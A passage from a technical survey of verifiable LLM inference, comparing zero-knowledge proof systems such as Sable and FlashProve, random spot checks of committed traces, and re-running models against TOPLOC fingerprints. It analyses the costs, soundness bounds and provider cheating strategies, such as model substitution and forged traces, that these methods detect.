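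At higher temperatures, the prover has to show that the random draw picked the right token. Sable converts the scores into whole-number weights, with 4,096 for the best token. At temperature 1, a token that scores 1 lower gets a weight of 1,507. With only these two tokens, the weights total 5,603. If the seed gives the fraction 0.8, the draw is 0.8 times 5,603, rounded down to 4,482. The first token is assigned the numbers from 0 to 4,095 and the second those from 4,096 to 5,602, so the reply must contain the second.

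These conditions leave a claim about the value of the scores' polynomial at a random point. Sumcheck turns it into two claims, one about the output of layer 64, the last layer, and one about the weights that produce the scores. The checks for layer 64 then turn the claim about its output into claims about its weights, intermediate values and input. Since the input of layer 64 is the output of layer 63, the prover can go on to layer 63 in the same way.

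The chain ends at the embedding table, which contains a starting vector for every token in the vocabulary. The verifier has the tokens, so it can determine which rows of the table the model should have used. One more sumcheck reduces the claim about those rows to a claim about the committed table.

The verifier is left with a large number of claims about committed polynomials at different points. Checking each one separately would make the proof enormous, so the prover combines them with random factors. For example, suppose it claims that $f(a) = 5$ and $g(b) = 9$. The verifier draws a random $\lambda$ and checks only that

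$$f(a) + \lambda\, g(b) = 5 + 9\lambda$$

If $f(a)$ is really 6, the two sides differ by 1. If $g(b)$ is wrong too, the errors cancel for at most one value of $\lambda$. Another sumcheck moves all the claims to a common point, and a single opening at 153 random positions then checks them all. Solberg combines each layer's claims while the layer's values are still in memory, then combines the results for all layers at the end. Before this change, the prover had to recompute every layer's trace twice more.

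### Replacing the verifier's random numbers

Sable's prover uses the Fiat–Shamir transform to get its random numbers from hashes. A single sumcheck needs only a few dozen such numbers, but Solberg counts about 510,000 in a proof for 4,096 tokens.

The hash must start with the statement the prover wants to prove, which includes the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply and the sampling policy. If the hash left out the reply, a dishonest prover could generate all the random numbers first and then look for a false reply that passes with them.

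The prover can't compute the random numbers in parallel because each one depends on the message before it. One layer needs several thousand rounds, so even a short delay in each would add up. Solberg therefore does the hashing on the GPU and spreads each hash over a group of threads, which cut this step from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds per round.

Solberg bounds the chance that a single attempt at cheating succeeds at $2^{-103.4}$. The weakest point is the final opening. If a committed table is false, one random position fails to reveal this with a probability of at most about 0.717, so the chance that all 153 positions fail is at most

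$$0.717^{153} \approx 2^{-73.4}$$

A dishonest prover could make many attempts in private, so Sable requires a lot of computation for each one. Before the prover learns the positions, it has to find a number whose hash meets a condition that only about one number in $2^{30}$ (roughly a billion) satisfies. An honest prover does this once per proof, but a dishonest one has to repeat it for every new attempt. Solberg counts this as another factor of $2^{-30}$. A machine computing a trillion hashes per second for a year would then have about a one in 400 billion chance of forging a proof.

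The analysis behind this figure treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, which is standard for such proofs, and requires all committed weights to lie within the permitted range. Anyone can check the range for an open model, but a closed model would need an extra proof that Solberg has not built. One step also combines published theorems in a way that no single theorem covers, although the safety margin at that step is large.

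### Speed and size on dense models

Gailly and colleagues tested DeepProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs, on two dense models (models that use all their weights for every token). It proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and 86 per minute for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. They report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduced the memory each machine needed.

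Sable proves inference for a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 tokens per second. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and a single processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Solberg estimates that the proof costs 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the speedup comes from newer hardware.

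The length of the conversation has a large effect. Four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, but one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds. The extra time goes into attention, where the work grows with the square of the sequence length.

Memory limits the prover too. The 4,096-token proof used up to 37 GiB on the GPU and 100 GiB in the host computer. For 16,384 tokens, these figures rose to 72 and 174 GiB.

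### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, a small network called the router scores 128 groups of weights, the experts, and sends each token to the 8 with the highest scores. The server skips the other 120, so the token uses about a tenth of the model's 30 billion parameters.

The proof also skips the experts a token doesn't use, because the trace contains a product of a token and an expert's weights only if the router sent the token to that expert. Doubling the number of experts would double the total size of their weights, but each token would still pass through 8 experts, and proving its matrix products would take no longer. The proving work per token therefore scales with the number of active parameters.

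The proof must show that each token went to the experts with the highest router scores, since a prover could otherwise send every token to the same few experts. In Sable, the prover commits to the lowest score among the chosen experts and shows that it selected every expert above this threshold and none below it. Suppose four experts have scores of 5, 9, 2 and 7, and each token goes to two. The correct choice is the experts with scores of 9 and 7, so the threshold is 7. If the prover chooses the experts with 9 and 5 instead, the threshold is 5, and the expert with 7 must be selected too. The proof then fails because that makes three experts instead of two.

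FlashProve, which Anthropic announced on 2 November 2026, applies this to Llama 4 Maverick, a model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Its developers include researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. Even with 4-bit weights, the model is too large for a single GPU, so the prover keeps the weights in about 290 GB of ordinary memory. According to Pogorelec, it sends them to the GPU in layer-sized segments.

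*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that on one H100, Nvidia's data-center GPU, FlashProve processes 111 tokens per second with a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, but only 17 with a single request. A single request therefore takes about 59 seconds and a batch of 24 about 221, so each additional request adds about 7 seconds. The other 52 seconds of a single request's time are fixed overhead, which a batch shares. Most of this overhead probably comes from handling the weights, because a batch needs the commitment to all 400 billion of them, however few each token uses.

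Batching reduces the computing time per proof but makes clients wait. With 24 requests, they get their proofs nearly four minutes after the batch starts. Increasing the batch to 64 requests raised the speed only to 123 tokens per second, and the developers consider that size unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

Checking the 18.78 MB proof for one request takes a client about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. The client also has to download the 6.5 MB weight commitment once. Each commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the provider has to repeat the 39-minute setup.

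Solberg compares the two systems by proving time per active parameter per token. By that measure, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable on dense models and 6 to 11 times faster on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of that model, almost as long as for Qwen2.5-32B, even though each token uses about a tenth as many parameters. The work of attention, rounding and handling the weights doesn't shrink in proportion to the active parameters, which may explain why a small mixture-of-experts model saves so little proving time.

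### What FlashProve and Sable prove about a reply

The two systems differ more in what they prove than in speed.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Longest sequence tested or allowed | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Tokens processed per second | 44 for one 4,096-token sequence | About 110 in batches of 24 |
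| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Verification | 19 seconds on one core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| Tokens whose choice is proved | Every generated token | One by default |
| Random sampling and stopping rule | Proved | Not proved |
| Soundness | Error of $2^{-103.4}$ per attempt, proved on paper | Machine-checked proof for the protocol |
| Weights hidden from the client | No | Yes |

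By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens, but the figure of 110 tokens per second includes every token the model reads in that window. To prove a 500-token reply this way, the provider would need 500 windows, one for each new token. If every window were full, the proofs would take about 77 minutes to generate on one H100 and total more than 9 GB.

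FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. According to Solberg, its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. This saves a lot of work but gives the provider some freedom to change the wording. With Sable's proof, the provider has no such freedom, because the prompt, seed and stopping rule allow exactly one reply.

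Sable would gradually reveal a model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret could use only FlashProve. An auditor checking an open model might prefer Sable because it proves a stronger statement about the reply.

Song points out that secrets can leak even when every proof is zero-knowledge. If a provider serves replies from the floating-point model but tries to prove them with the integer model, some proofs will fail. Which ones fail depends on the hidden scores, so a missing proof gives the client a little information about them. Song shows that with enough queries, any such failure rate above zero lets an observer distinguish between secrets that the proofs should hide.

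Serving the integer model avoids most of these failures, but a rare input may still push an intermediate value out of its permitted range. In Sable, the honest prover must stop when this happens. With open weights, the client can run the integer model to confirm that the failure was genuine. A closed version of Sable would need another way to handle these failures.

### Proving layers separately

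A prover can also write a separate proof for each layer. *NANOZK* does this and links the proofs by requiring the hash of each layer's output to match the hash of the next layer's input. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time, and no machine needs memory for the whole model.

The verifier has to check every proof in the chain, because a provider could cheat in any layer it skipped. The chance of accepting a false proof adds up over the layers, but slowly. For a model with $L$ layers, the total error is at most

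$$\epsilon_{\text{total}} \le 3(L+2)\cdot 2^{-\lambda}$$

where $2^{-\lambda}$ is the error for a single layer. With 32 layers and $\lambda = 128$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-37}$.

The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes in total for a 12-layer model. They use commitments based on elliptic curves, whose openings are only a few kilobytes, whereas Sable and FlashProve proofs must include many hashes and opened values. But elliptic-curve arithmetic is slow, and a large quantum computer could break this type of commitment. Anthropic says that FlashProve, which relies on hash functions, would remain secure against such a computer.

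*NANOZK* is also far from the scale of the other systems. The largest complete layer it measured had vectors of 128 numbers and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with vectors of 5,120 numbers. For GPT-2, which has vectors of 768 numbers, the paper gives only a projected proving time of 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

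Yang and colleagues divide the computation further in OpenLLM, giving each type of operator its own zero-knowledge proof. A designer can combine these proofs for a new model without inventing a new proof system. Like the proofs in Sable and FlashProve, they require no interaction with the verifier.

### Shrinking proofs by recursion

A proof of over 100 MiB is inconvenient for a client who only wants to check a short answer. Recursion can make it smaller. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can run the verifier's program on the large proof and prove that the program accepted it. The client receives only this second proof. If the second proof is zero-knowledge, it also hides the values that the first one revealed.

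Recursion works only if checking the first proof takes much less computation than running the model, because the prover must also prove that check. Sable's check is mostly hashing. Solberg reduced the hashing from 17.8 million to 4.2 million steps for a 4,096-token proof, and built a component that proves each step in 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, proving all the hashing would take about 12 seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds for the original proof, but the rest of the recursive system hasn't been built yet.

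Many designers use special hash functions for recursion, built from field arithmetic so that proofs about them take less computation. Solberg keeps BLAKE3, an ordinary fast hash function. This makes the recursive step larger, but the system's security doesn't depend on a second hash function.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a complete framework that recursively combines proofs for parts of a model into one proof, whose size stays constant as the model grows.

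The startup Attestable claims to have small proofs already. In August 2026 it reported proving 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4 to 8 MiB that take less than a second to check. The speeds are plausible, since Sable proves 41 to 65 tokens per second for a model of similar size on sequences of the same lengths. The proof sizes and checking times would be a much bigger improvement. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* found that as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that outsiders could use to re-run the benchmarks. The company had also not named its proof system, so outsiders could not examine its soundness.

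### Machine-checked proofs of the protocol

A published design can still have errors. A proof system for a transformer contains hundreds of small conditions, and a dishonest prover can cheat if even one is missing. While developing Sable, Solberg found such a gap in the rounding rule. A random search produced false values that passed every check because they wrapped around in the finite field. An additional bound now excludes them. Sable's analysis is still a proof on paper, though, and a similar gap could have escaped notice.

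FlashProve reduces this risk by stating its protocol in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proving there that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. FlashProve also includes a verifier written in Lean and a proof that this verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers.

The Lean verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier works on ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that nobody had tested. A client who doubts an important result could recheck it with the Lean verifier.

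The prover, which runs on the GPU, has no machine-checked guarantees. This does not weaken soundness, because a correct verifier rejects a false proof whatever program produced it. But zero knowledge depends on the prover hiding the weights properly. For example, if a programming error made the prover reuse random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs could reveal information about the weights and still pass verification. The provider would have to find such an error through ordinary testing and code review.

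FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and running code. Pogorelec reports that the developers do not guarantee that the three match, so somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code. The developers provide an interactive visualizer to help with this.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, make the same point about machine-checked proofs in general in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to write, stating the right thing to prove is increasingly the hard part. For example, if the Lean version of softmax used the wrong temperature, Lean could still confirm that a proof was valid, but the proof would be about a different model from the one being run.

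## Random spot checks of a committed trace

A succinct proof covers every step of the computation, and the prover must do extra work for each one. Spot checks reduce that work. The prover commits to the whole trace, the verifier picks a few steps at random, and the prover opens or proves only those. The other steps go unchecked, so the verifier accepts a small, known chance of missing an error.

### How many checks are enough

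Suppose a fraction $s$ of the steps is wrong. A randomly picked step is correct with probability $1-s$, and $k$ independent picks are all correct with probability $(1-s)^k$. The verifier therefore finds at least one wrong step with probability

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If 10% of the steps are wrong, ten checks find an error 65% of the time, and 44 checks find one 99% of the time, because $0.9^{44}$ is about 0.0097.

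The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of steps that are wrong, not on the length of the trace. If 10% are wrong, 44 checks give the verifier a 99% chance of finding a wrong step, whether the trace has a thousand steps or a billion. If 1% are wrong, it needs 459 checks for the same chance. If only one step in a million-step trace is wrong, it has to check 990,000 different steps, which is almost the whole trace.

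The polynomial commitments in a succinct proof avoid this problem with an error-correcting code, which spreads one false entry over most of the encoded table. A code can't spread a false step in a trace the same way, because it would encode whatever values the prover recorded. A prover can change one value and compute everything after it honestly, leaving a single wrong step. Spot checks are therefore better at catching a prover who wants to save money than one who wants to change an answer, because avoiding a large share of the computation usually means skipping or simplifying a large share of the steps.

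Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, combine spot checks with succinct proofs. They cut an integer version of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, roughly two per layer. The prover commits to the values that pass between chunks and then proves only five chunks: the two that handle the prompt and the reply, and three drawn at random from the other 161. If the draws can't repeat, $k$ draws from $M$ chunks miss all $b$ wrong ones with probability

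$$\binom{M-b}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

If one chunk is wrong, the verifier has a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of catching it in a single audit. If the provider repeats the cheat, the chance of catching it at least once reaches 50% after 37 audits with fresh draws and 95% after 160.

Proving only a sample of the chunks saves less time than the sample's size suggests. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks (15%) took 277 seconds, which is 22% of the 1,256 seconds for all 47. Lim and Yong also put 12 requests into one proof, which cut the proving time per request from 99 to 15 seconds. But the 12 requests then share one random draw of chunks, so counting them as 12 separate chances to catch the provider overestimates the deterrent.

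### Drawing the sample after the commitment

All these probabilities assume that the prover can't predict the sample. A prover who knew it in advance could compute those steps correctly and invent the rest. The simplest safeguard is for the client to send the random number that determines the sample only after it has received the root of the Merkle tree.

If no client is online to pick the positions, public randomness can be used instead, as long as the random value doesn't exist yet when the prover commits. *SciCheck* (2026), which applies spot checks to training runs, suggests using the hash of the next block on a blockchain. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a network pays verifiers and has to check that they did their work. After they post their commitments, the network draws positions with a verifiable random function, whose output anyone can check and nobody can bias. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces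 for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider publishes a root that covers the request and the reply, so it can't switch to another trace when the verifier asks for random positions.

If the prover instead derives the sample itself with the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can retry in private. Whenever the sample includes a wrong step, the prover changes some value in the false part of the trace, which gives a new root and a new sample. Each attempt is far more likely to succeed than one against a succinct proof. With 44 checks and a trace that is 10% wrong, the prover needs about 100 attempts on average.

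Lim and Yong timed this attack on GPT-2. With two of 25 chunks wrong and ten checks, a single draw catches the prover 65% of the time. A prover who could retry escaped after three attempts on average, and after 16 in the worst of 200 trials. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, because the prover only had to redo a small part of the commitment, without rerunning the model.

An outside challenge stops this, but only if the provider can register only one commitment per request. If it could register a thousand and choose one after seeing the random value, it would have a thousand attempts. It would also get extra attempts if it could pick which day's public random value to use, or refuse an unfavourable challenge and start over.

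The alternative is to let the prover retry and make enough checks to withstand it. If the prover makes $Q$ attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most $Q(1-s)^k$. For FlashProve-Next, Song assumes $2^{64}$ attempts and wants a total error of at most $2^{-40}$, half of which is reserved for sampling. The number of checks is then the smallest $k$ with

$$2^{64}(1-s)^k \le 2^{-41}$$

If half the steps are wrong, each random check halves the chance that the errors go undetected, so 105 checks are enough. If a tenth are wrong, each check multiplies that chance by 0.9, and the verifier needs 691 checks to make it as small.

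| Wrong fraction | Checks for 99% detection, one attempt | Checks for an error of $2^{-40}$, $2^{64}$ attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 327 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 691 |

### A random path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues found that the obvious spot check is too weak to expose a substituted model. This check takes one neuron (one entry of an intermediate vector) from anywhere in the network and recomputes its value from its recorded inputs and the committed weights. When two related models process the same input, their values differ mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer will probably pass even if the output is wrong.

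Their protocol instead checks a chain of neurons from the output back to the input. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recomputes its value in the same way. It then checks a random neuron that feeds into the first, and continues until it reaches the input. Every path passes through the late layers and ends at numbers that the client supplied and the prover can't change.

#### Do different models leave different traces?

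The test works only if another model leaves a sufficiently different trace, a property that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. Research comparing neural networks offers some support, since models with different outputs must differ internally in at least one layer. But a test that looks at one neuron per layer needs differences in many places, so the protocol rests on a stronger assumption. For a given population of models and prompts, whenever two outputs differ by at least $\delta_{\text{out}}$, the traces must differ by at least $\delta_{\text{trace}}$, except with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. If the path test misses traces that far apart with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, a substitute escapes with probability at most

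$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

because either the traces have to be unusually close or the test has to be unlucky.

This guarantee covers only a provider who runs another model and hands over that model's genuine trace. It doesn't cover forged traces, and a substitute model may pass the check on any prompt where its output is close to the right one.

To test the assumption, the team trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One learned to tell dogs from cats and the other learned to tell dogs from squirrels. Both then processed 3,522 pictures of dogs. Across 176,100 random paths, the average difference between their values along a path never fell below 0.070. The first layers were almost identical, and the differences grew in later layers. Two copies that learned to tell dogs from cats using different dog photos were also distinguishable, with a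 minimum average difference of 0.081.

The language-model test compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5% on average. On 25 texts, the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

These results support trace separation, but the experiments make a different comparison from the verifier's. They apply the promised model's weights to the substitute's values and compare the result with the promised model's true value. A verifier doesn't know the true value, so it compares the result with the value the prover recorded. The two comparisons are probably related, but a large gap in one doesn't guarantee a large gap in the other. The experiments also left out quantized copies, which are among the most tempting substitutes.

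#### Forged traces

In one attack, Anchuri and colleagues swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens, then adjusted the values entering Llama's first block to produce the altered scores. In every attempt, the values along the tested paths differed from the true ones, on average by at least 0.031. But if a prover changes an early value and computes the rest honestly, all the later steps are correct for the committed weights, even if their values are far from the true ones, so a test that only checks individual steps has to catch the change where it enters.

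The permitted rounding error also affects how easy forgery is. On a three-layer toy network, the team worked backward from the output to invent matching values. These passed the checks on all three layers in 73% of cases with a tolerance of 0.1, and in none with a tolerance of 0.001.

A prover can also confine a change to one neuron. A path passes through one neuron per layer, so in a layer of $N$ neurons it includes the altered one with probability $1/N$. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 0.02%. Detecting the change with 99% probability would take almost 19,000 paths, and their openings would take up more space than the model itself. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary forgeries of a language model's trace as an open problem, except where a second, honest server can dispute the claim.

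#### Speed

The protocol is very fast. It was timed on Llama-2-7B with an ordinary gaming GPU. zkLLM was run on the same machine, but its proof size comes from the zkLLM paper.

| | Path test | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds |
| Verifier's time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The prover does about 67,000 times less work because it only hashes values that inference has already produced. The proof is about 19 times larger than zkLLM's. Half of the proof is model weights along the path, which the client needs because it holds only a commitment to them. zkLLM's proof also tests far more of the computation and keeps the weights secret.

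The path test needs a verifier to send the random challenge. Anchuri and colleagues have no secure version in which the prover derives its own path. The danger would be that a cheating prover could retry until it passed, since each attempt has a high chance of escaping detection.

### Spot checks of native floating point

FlashProve-Next applies spot checks to closed models that run in ordinary floating point. The provider answers the request first. A background program then commits to the recorded trace, draws the sample and writes a zero-knowledge proof that the sampled steps are correct. The client doesn't learn which steps were sampled or what they contain.

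Song draws each step with probability proportional to the compute it takes. Suppose nine steps take one unit each and a tenth takes 91. A provider who skips only the largest step saves 91% of the compute. A single uniform draw would land on that step 10% of the time, but a weighted draw lands on it 91% of the time. With this weighting, the fraction $s$ is the share of the compute that is wrong, which is close to what a cheating provider hopes to save. The model's commitment includes the table of compute per step, so the provider can't change the weights afterwards.

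The draws come from three separate pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. A single pool would make cheating on the reply harder to detect when the prompt is long. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate all of it with a cheaper model and still do about 95% of the computation correctly. With 105 draws from each pool, a full proof contains 315 checks.

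As in TAO, the proof checks each sampled operator's recorded output against a rounding allowance for the recorded inputs, so the provider doesn't need an integer model. The method also shares TAO's weakness that small permitted deviations could add up to a different answer. Lim and Yong cite a 2026 result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations in each layer steer the final output.

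A draw can also include some of the steps that led up to the chosen one. This is needed to catch certain shortcuts that leave the compute-heavy steps formally correct and introduce errors only in steps that take little compute. The design goes back three stages, but the 315-check proof that Song has run went back only one.

#### Calibration

The rounding allowances must be wide enough for the rounding on real GPUs, or honest providers will fail the checks. Song ran Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B honestly and tested all 392,928 recorded steps. Every step stayed within its allowance, although the closest used 99.4% of it. On a newer GPU, five models, including a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, produced no false alarms in about 1.85 million checks of matrix products and 1.96 million checks of other operations.

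These results depend on the right settings. By default, the PyTorch library lets the GPU round some partial sums to BF16. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in two of Qwen3-0.6B's matrix products fell outside their allowance, by up to 31 times, so an honest provider would have failed most of those checks.

The provider can keep its weights, number format and batching, but it has to make a few other changes to serving. Keeping partial sums and final scores in FP32 slowed Qwen3-0.6B by 1–3%. Song's rule for choosing tokens, which is easier to prove than the usual one, slowed decoding by another 4–7%. Recording the trace initially cut decoding speed by 53–85%, but a later version that copies the values without making the GPU wait cut it by 1–13% on Qwen3-4B.

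Song also measured how much of the compute would be wrong under common cheats. On Qwen3-0.6B, running a smaller model in its place made 82% of the compute wrong, and quantizing the weights to four or eight bits made 68% wrong. Counting the preceding steps as well raised both figures to 100%. The eight-bit tests simulated the format in software, and Song has not yet tested widely used quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ.

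#### Proving times

Song has measured two complete proofs at full strength, both for short replies from Qwen3-0.6B.

| | 315 checks | 153 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the sample | Prover's own hashes | Seed from outside |
| Target error | $2^{-40}$ over $2^{64}$ attempts | $2^{-20}$ over $2^{30}$ attempts |
| GPU | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | RTX 6000D |
| Total proving time | 3,878 seconds | 570 seconds |
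| Compared with inference | About 1,009 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | 149.8 MB | 8 MiB |
| Verification | 12.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

The GPU, the number of checks and the proof system all changed between the two runs, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. The shorter proof requires the client or an auditor to hold the provider's commitment before anyone releases the seed.

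Work on larger models is less advanced. Song has proved a reply from Qwen3-4B in 273 seconds, but with only six checks. For long conversations there are only estimates. Song expects a proof to need 3.3 to 3.5 billion committed values with 4,096 tokens of context, and 5.2 to 6.6 billion with 32,768. The 315-check run used 5.25 billion for only 152 tokens, so these estimates may be too low.

Proofs take about 100 times as long as inference, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies. The provider has to commit to its replies before it learns which ones will be proved. By the formula for spot checks, a provider tested at a 1% rate would have to cheat on 459 replies before the chance of testing at least one of them reached 99%.

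#### What the thresholds permit

FlashProve-Next sets $s$ to 0.5 by default, so the proof's claim remains true even if just under half of the computation in a pool is wrong, or just under half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song writes that a provider could do this on every reply and still pass.

The draws are stricter than the claim, because every sampled step has to be correct. If 49% of a pool were wrong, a prover would need about $2^{102}$ attempts to get a clean sample. If 10% were wrong, the prover would need about 64,000, which is feasible if each attempt takes milliseconds. If a provider changed one token in a 500-token reply, 105 draws would miss it 81% of the time on the first attempt. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise the total to 2,073 checks and multiply the proving work by about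 6.6.

For one method of skipping every other layer, Song says in one place that 38% of the compute is wrong and in another that 99% is. Only the higher figure is above the default threshold.

The rounding allowances also let a provider skip some computation. In a long conversation, most earlier tokens receive tiny attention weights, and leaving them out can change the result by less than rounding does. On Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, Song found that a provider who knew in advance which tokens to ignore could skip 52–55% of the computation without detection. Recording one more number for each attention head reduces this to 33–37%. A real provider would skip less, since it doesn't know the attention weights before computing them.

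Song also excludes cheats designed around the proof system's checks. Some of these could avoid much of the computation for a prompt, though nobody has measured their effect on the quality of the reply. To rule them out, the proof would have to follow each sampled step all the way back through the network, which would multiply the computation needed for the proof by roughly the number of layers.

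## Re-running the model against fingerprints or a shared seed

A verifier who holds the weights and has a GPU can check a reply without any proof. It feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, as in prefill, and compares the results with what the provider sent. The provider does almost no extra work and can keep serving the model in ordinary floating point. The check mainly uses the verifier's GPU time.

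### The cost of a re-run

Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 14 GB of weights. It runs on a GPU that can read 2 TB per second from its memory and do 300 trillion operations per second. To generate one token for a single user, the GPU has to read all the weights, which takes 7 milliseconds, so a 128-token reply takes about 900 milliseconds. To check that reply together with a 512-token prompt, the verifier processes all 640 tokens at once. This takes two operations per weight per token, or about 9 trillion in total, which the GPU finishes in 30 milliseconds, about 3% of the time it took to generate the reply.

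*VeriLLM*, the design for a network that pays verifiers to re-run replies, reports similar measurements. With the same prompt and reply lengths and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33, or 2.6%. The paper's headline figure is lower, at about 1%. It comes from a formula that divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens and sets the result to 0.01. That ratio would be 80% for the test above, and it doesn't measure the work of checking, because the verifier has to process the reply as well as the prompt. The 33 milliseconds exclude 46 for relaying and signing messages and 15 for blockchain entries. The 33 milliseconds are also elapsed time, so if several verifiers check the same reply in parallel, the total GPU time is several times higher.

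Batching makes a bigger difference. The calculation assumed a server that generates text for one user at a time. Serving many users together greatly reduces the server time needed to decode each token but speeds up prefill only a little. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prefill processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as decoding in practice, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3 to 10 times.

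If generating a token takes five times as much GPU time as processing one in prefill, the request with 512 prompt tokens and 128 reply tokens takes 512 + 5·128 = 1,152 units. Checking it takes 512 + 128 = 640 units, or 56% of the original GPU time. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 2,000, the check takes 21%. A verifier who wants to use only 1% has to check a random sample of replies.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

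The verifier also needs something to compare. If it doesn't know the random draws behind the reply, the text alone shows only whether each token was plausible. TOPLOC, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, has the provider send a fingerprint with the reply, meaning a short summary of values from inside the model. It works as follows:

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the model's final vectors and picks out the 128 largest values. Rounding changes large values little in proportion to their size.
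2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each consisting of a value's position and the value itself. The arithmetic is in a finite field whose elements fit into two bytes.
3. It sends the 128 coefficients, which take 256 bytes, and two more bytes that tell the verifier how to shorten the positions to fit the field.
4. The verifier re-runs the model, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It then compares the results with its own values.

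With two values instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line. If the values are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7, the provider sends the line $2x - 1$. A verifier who finds its largest values at the same positions evaluates the line there and gets 5 and 13. If rounding has pushed position 8 ahead of position 7, the line gives 15 at position 8, which is unrelated to the model's value there, so the verifier has to tolerate a few wrong values. This encoding lets the provider send one number per point without listing the positions. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, 258 bytes replace about 262,000 bytes.

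The verifier compares floating-point numbers by their exponent, which gives the power of two, and their mantissa, which gives the digits. It counts how many exponents differ and, where they agree, computes the mean and median difference between the mantissas. The fingerprint passes if all three numbers are below fixed thresholds.

TOPLOC reported no false positives or false negatives in tests that covered several types of GPU and changes to the model, the prompt and the number format. Karvonen and colleagues later found that using a single set of thresholds for all models misses small changes such as quantization. When they fitted the decision rule to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantization from TOPLOC's fingerprints within a few tokens.

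Small changes are harder to detect when the provider and verifier use different hardware. In one test, the provider stored the KV cache of Qwen3-30B-A3B in 8 bits instead of 16. For near-perfect detection, TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes of fingerprint per token when both used Nvidia's H200, but 32 bytes when the provider used the older A100. TOPLOC's standard setting is about 8 bytes per token.

Measurements in *VeriLLM* suggest that cruder changes can be detected even between very different machines. When an Apple M4 processor checked honest output from an Nvidia RTX 5090, at most 5% of the sampled values had different exponents, compared with 16–19% for a quantized copy of the model.

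The error rate also depends on the attacker. Baser and colleagues designed attacks that alter earlier layers or the prompt but barely change the largest final values. TOPLOC detected 82.59% of the attacks in their main comparison. In a separate test, it detected 62% of cases in which the provider used 4-bit weights.

#### Fingerprints of text from another model

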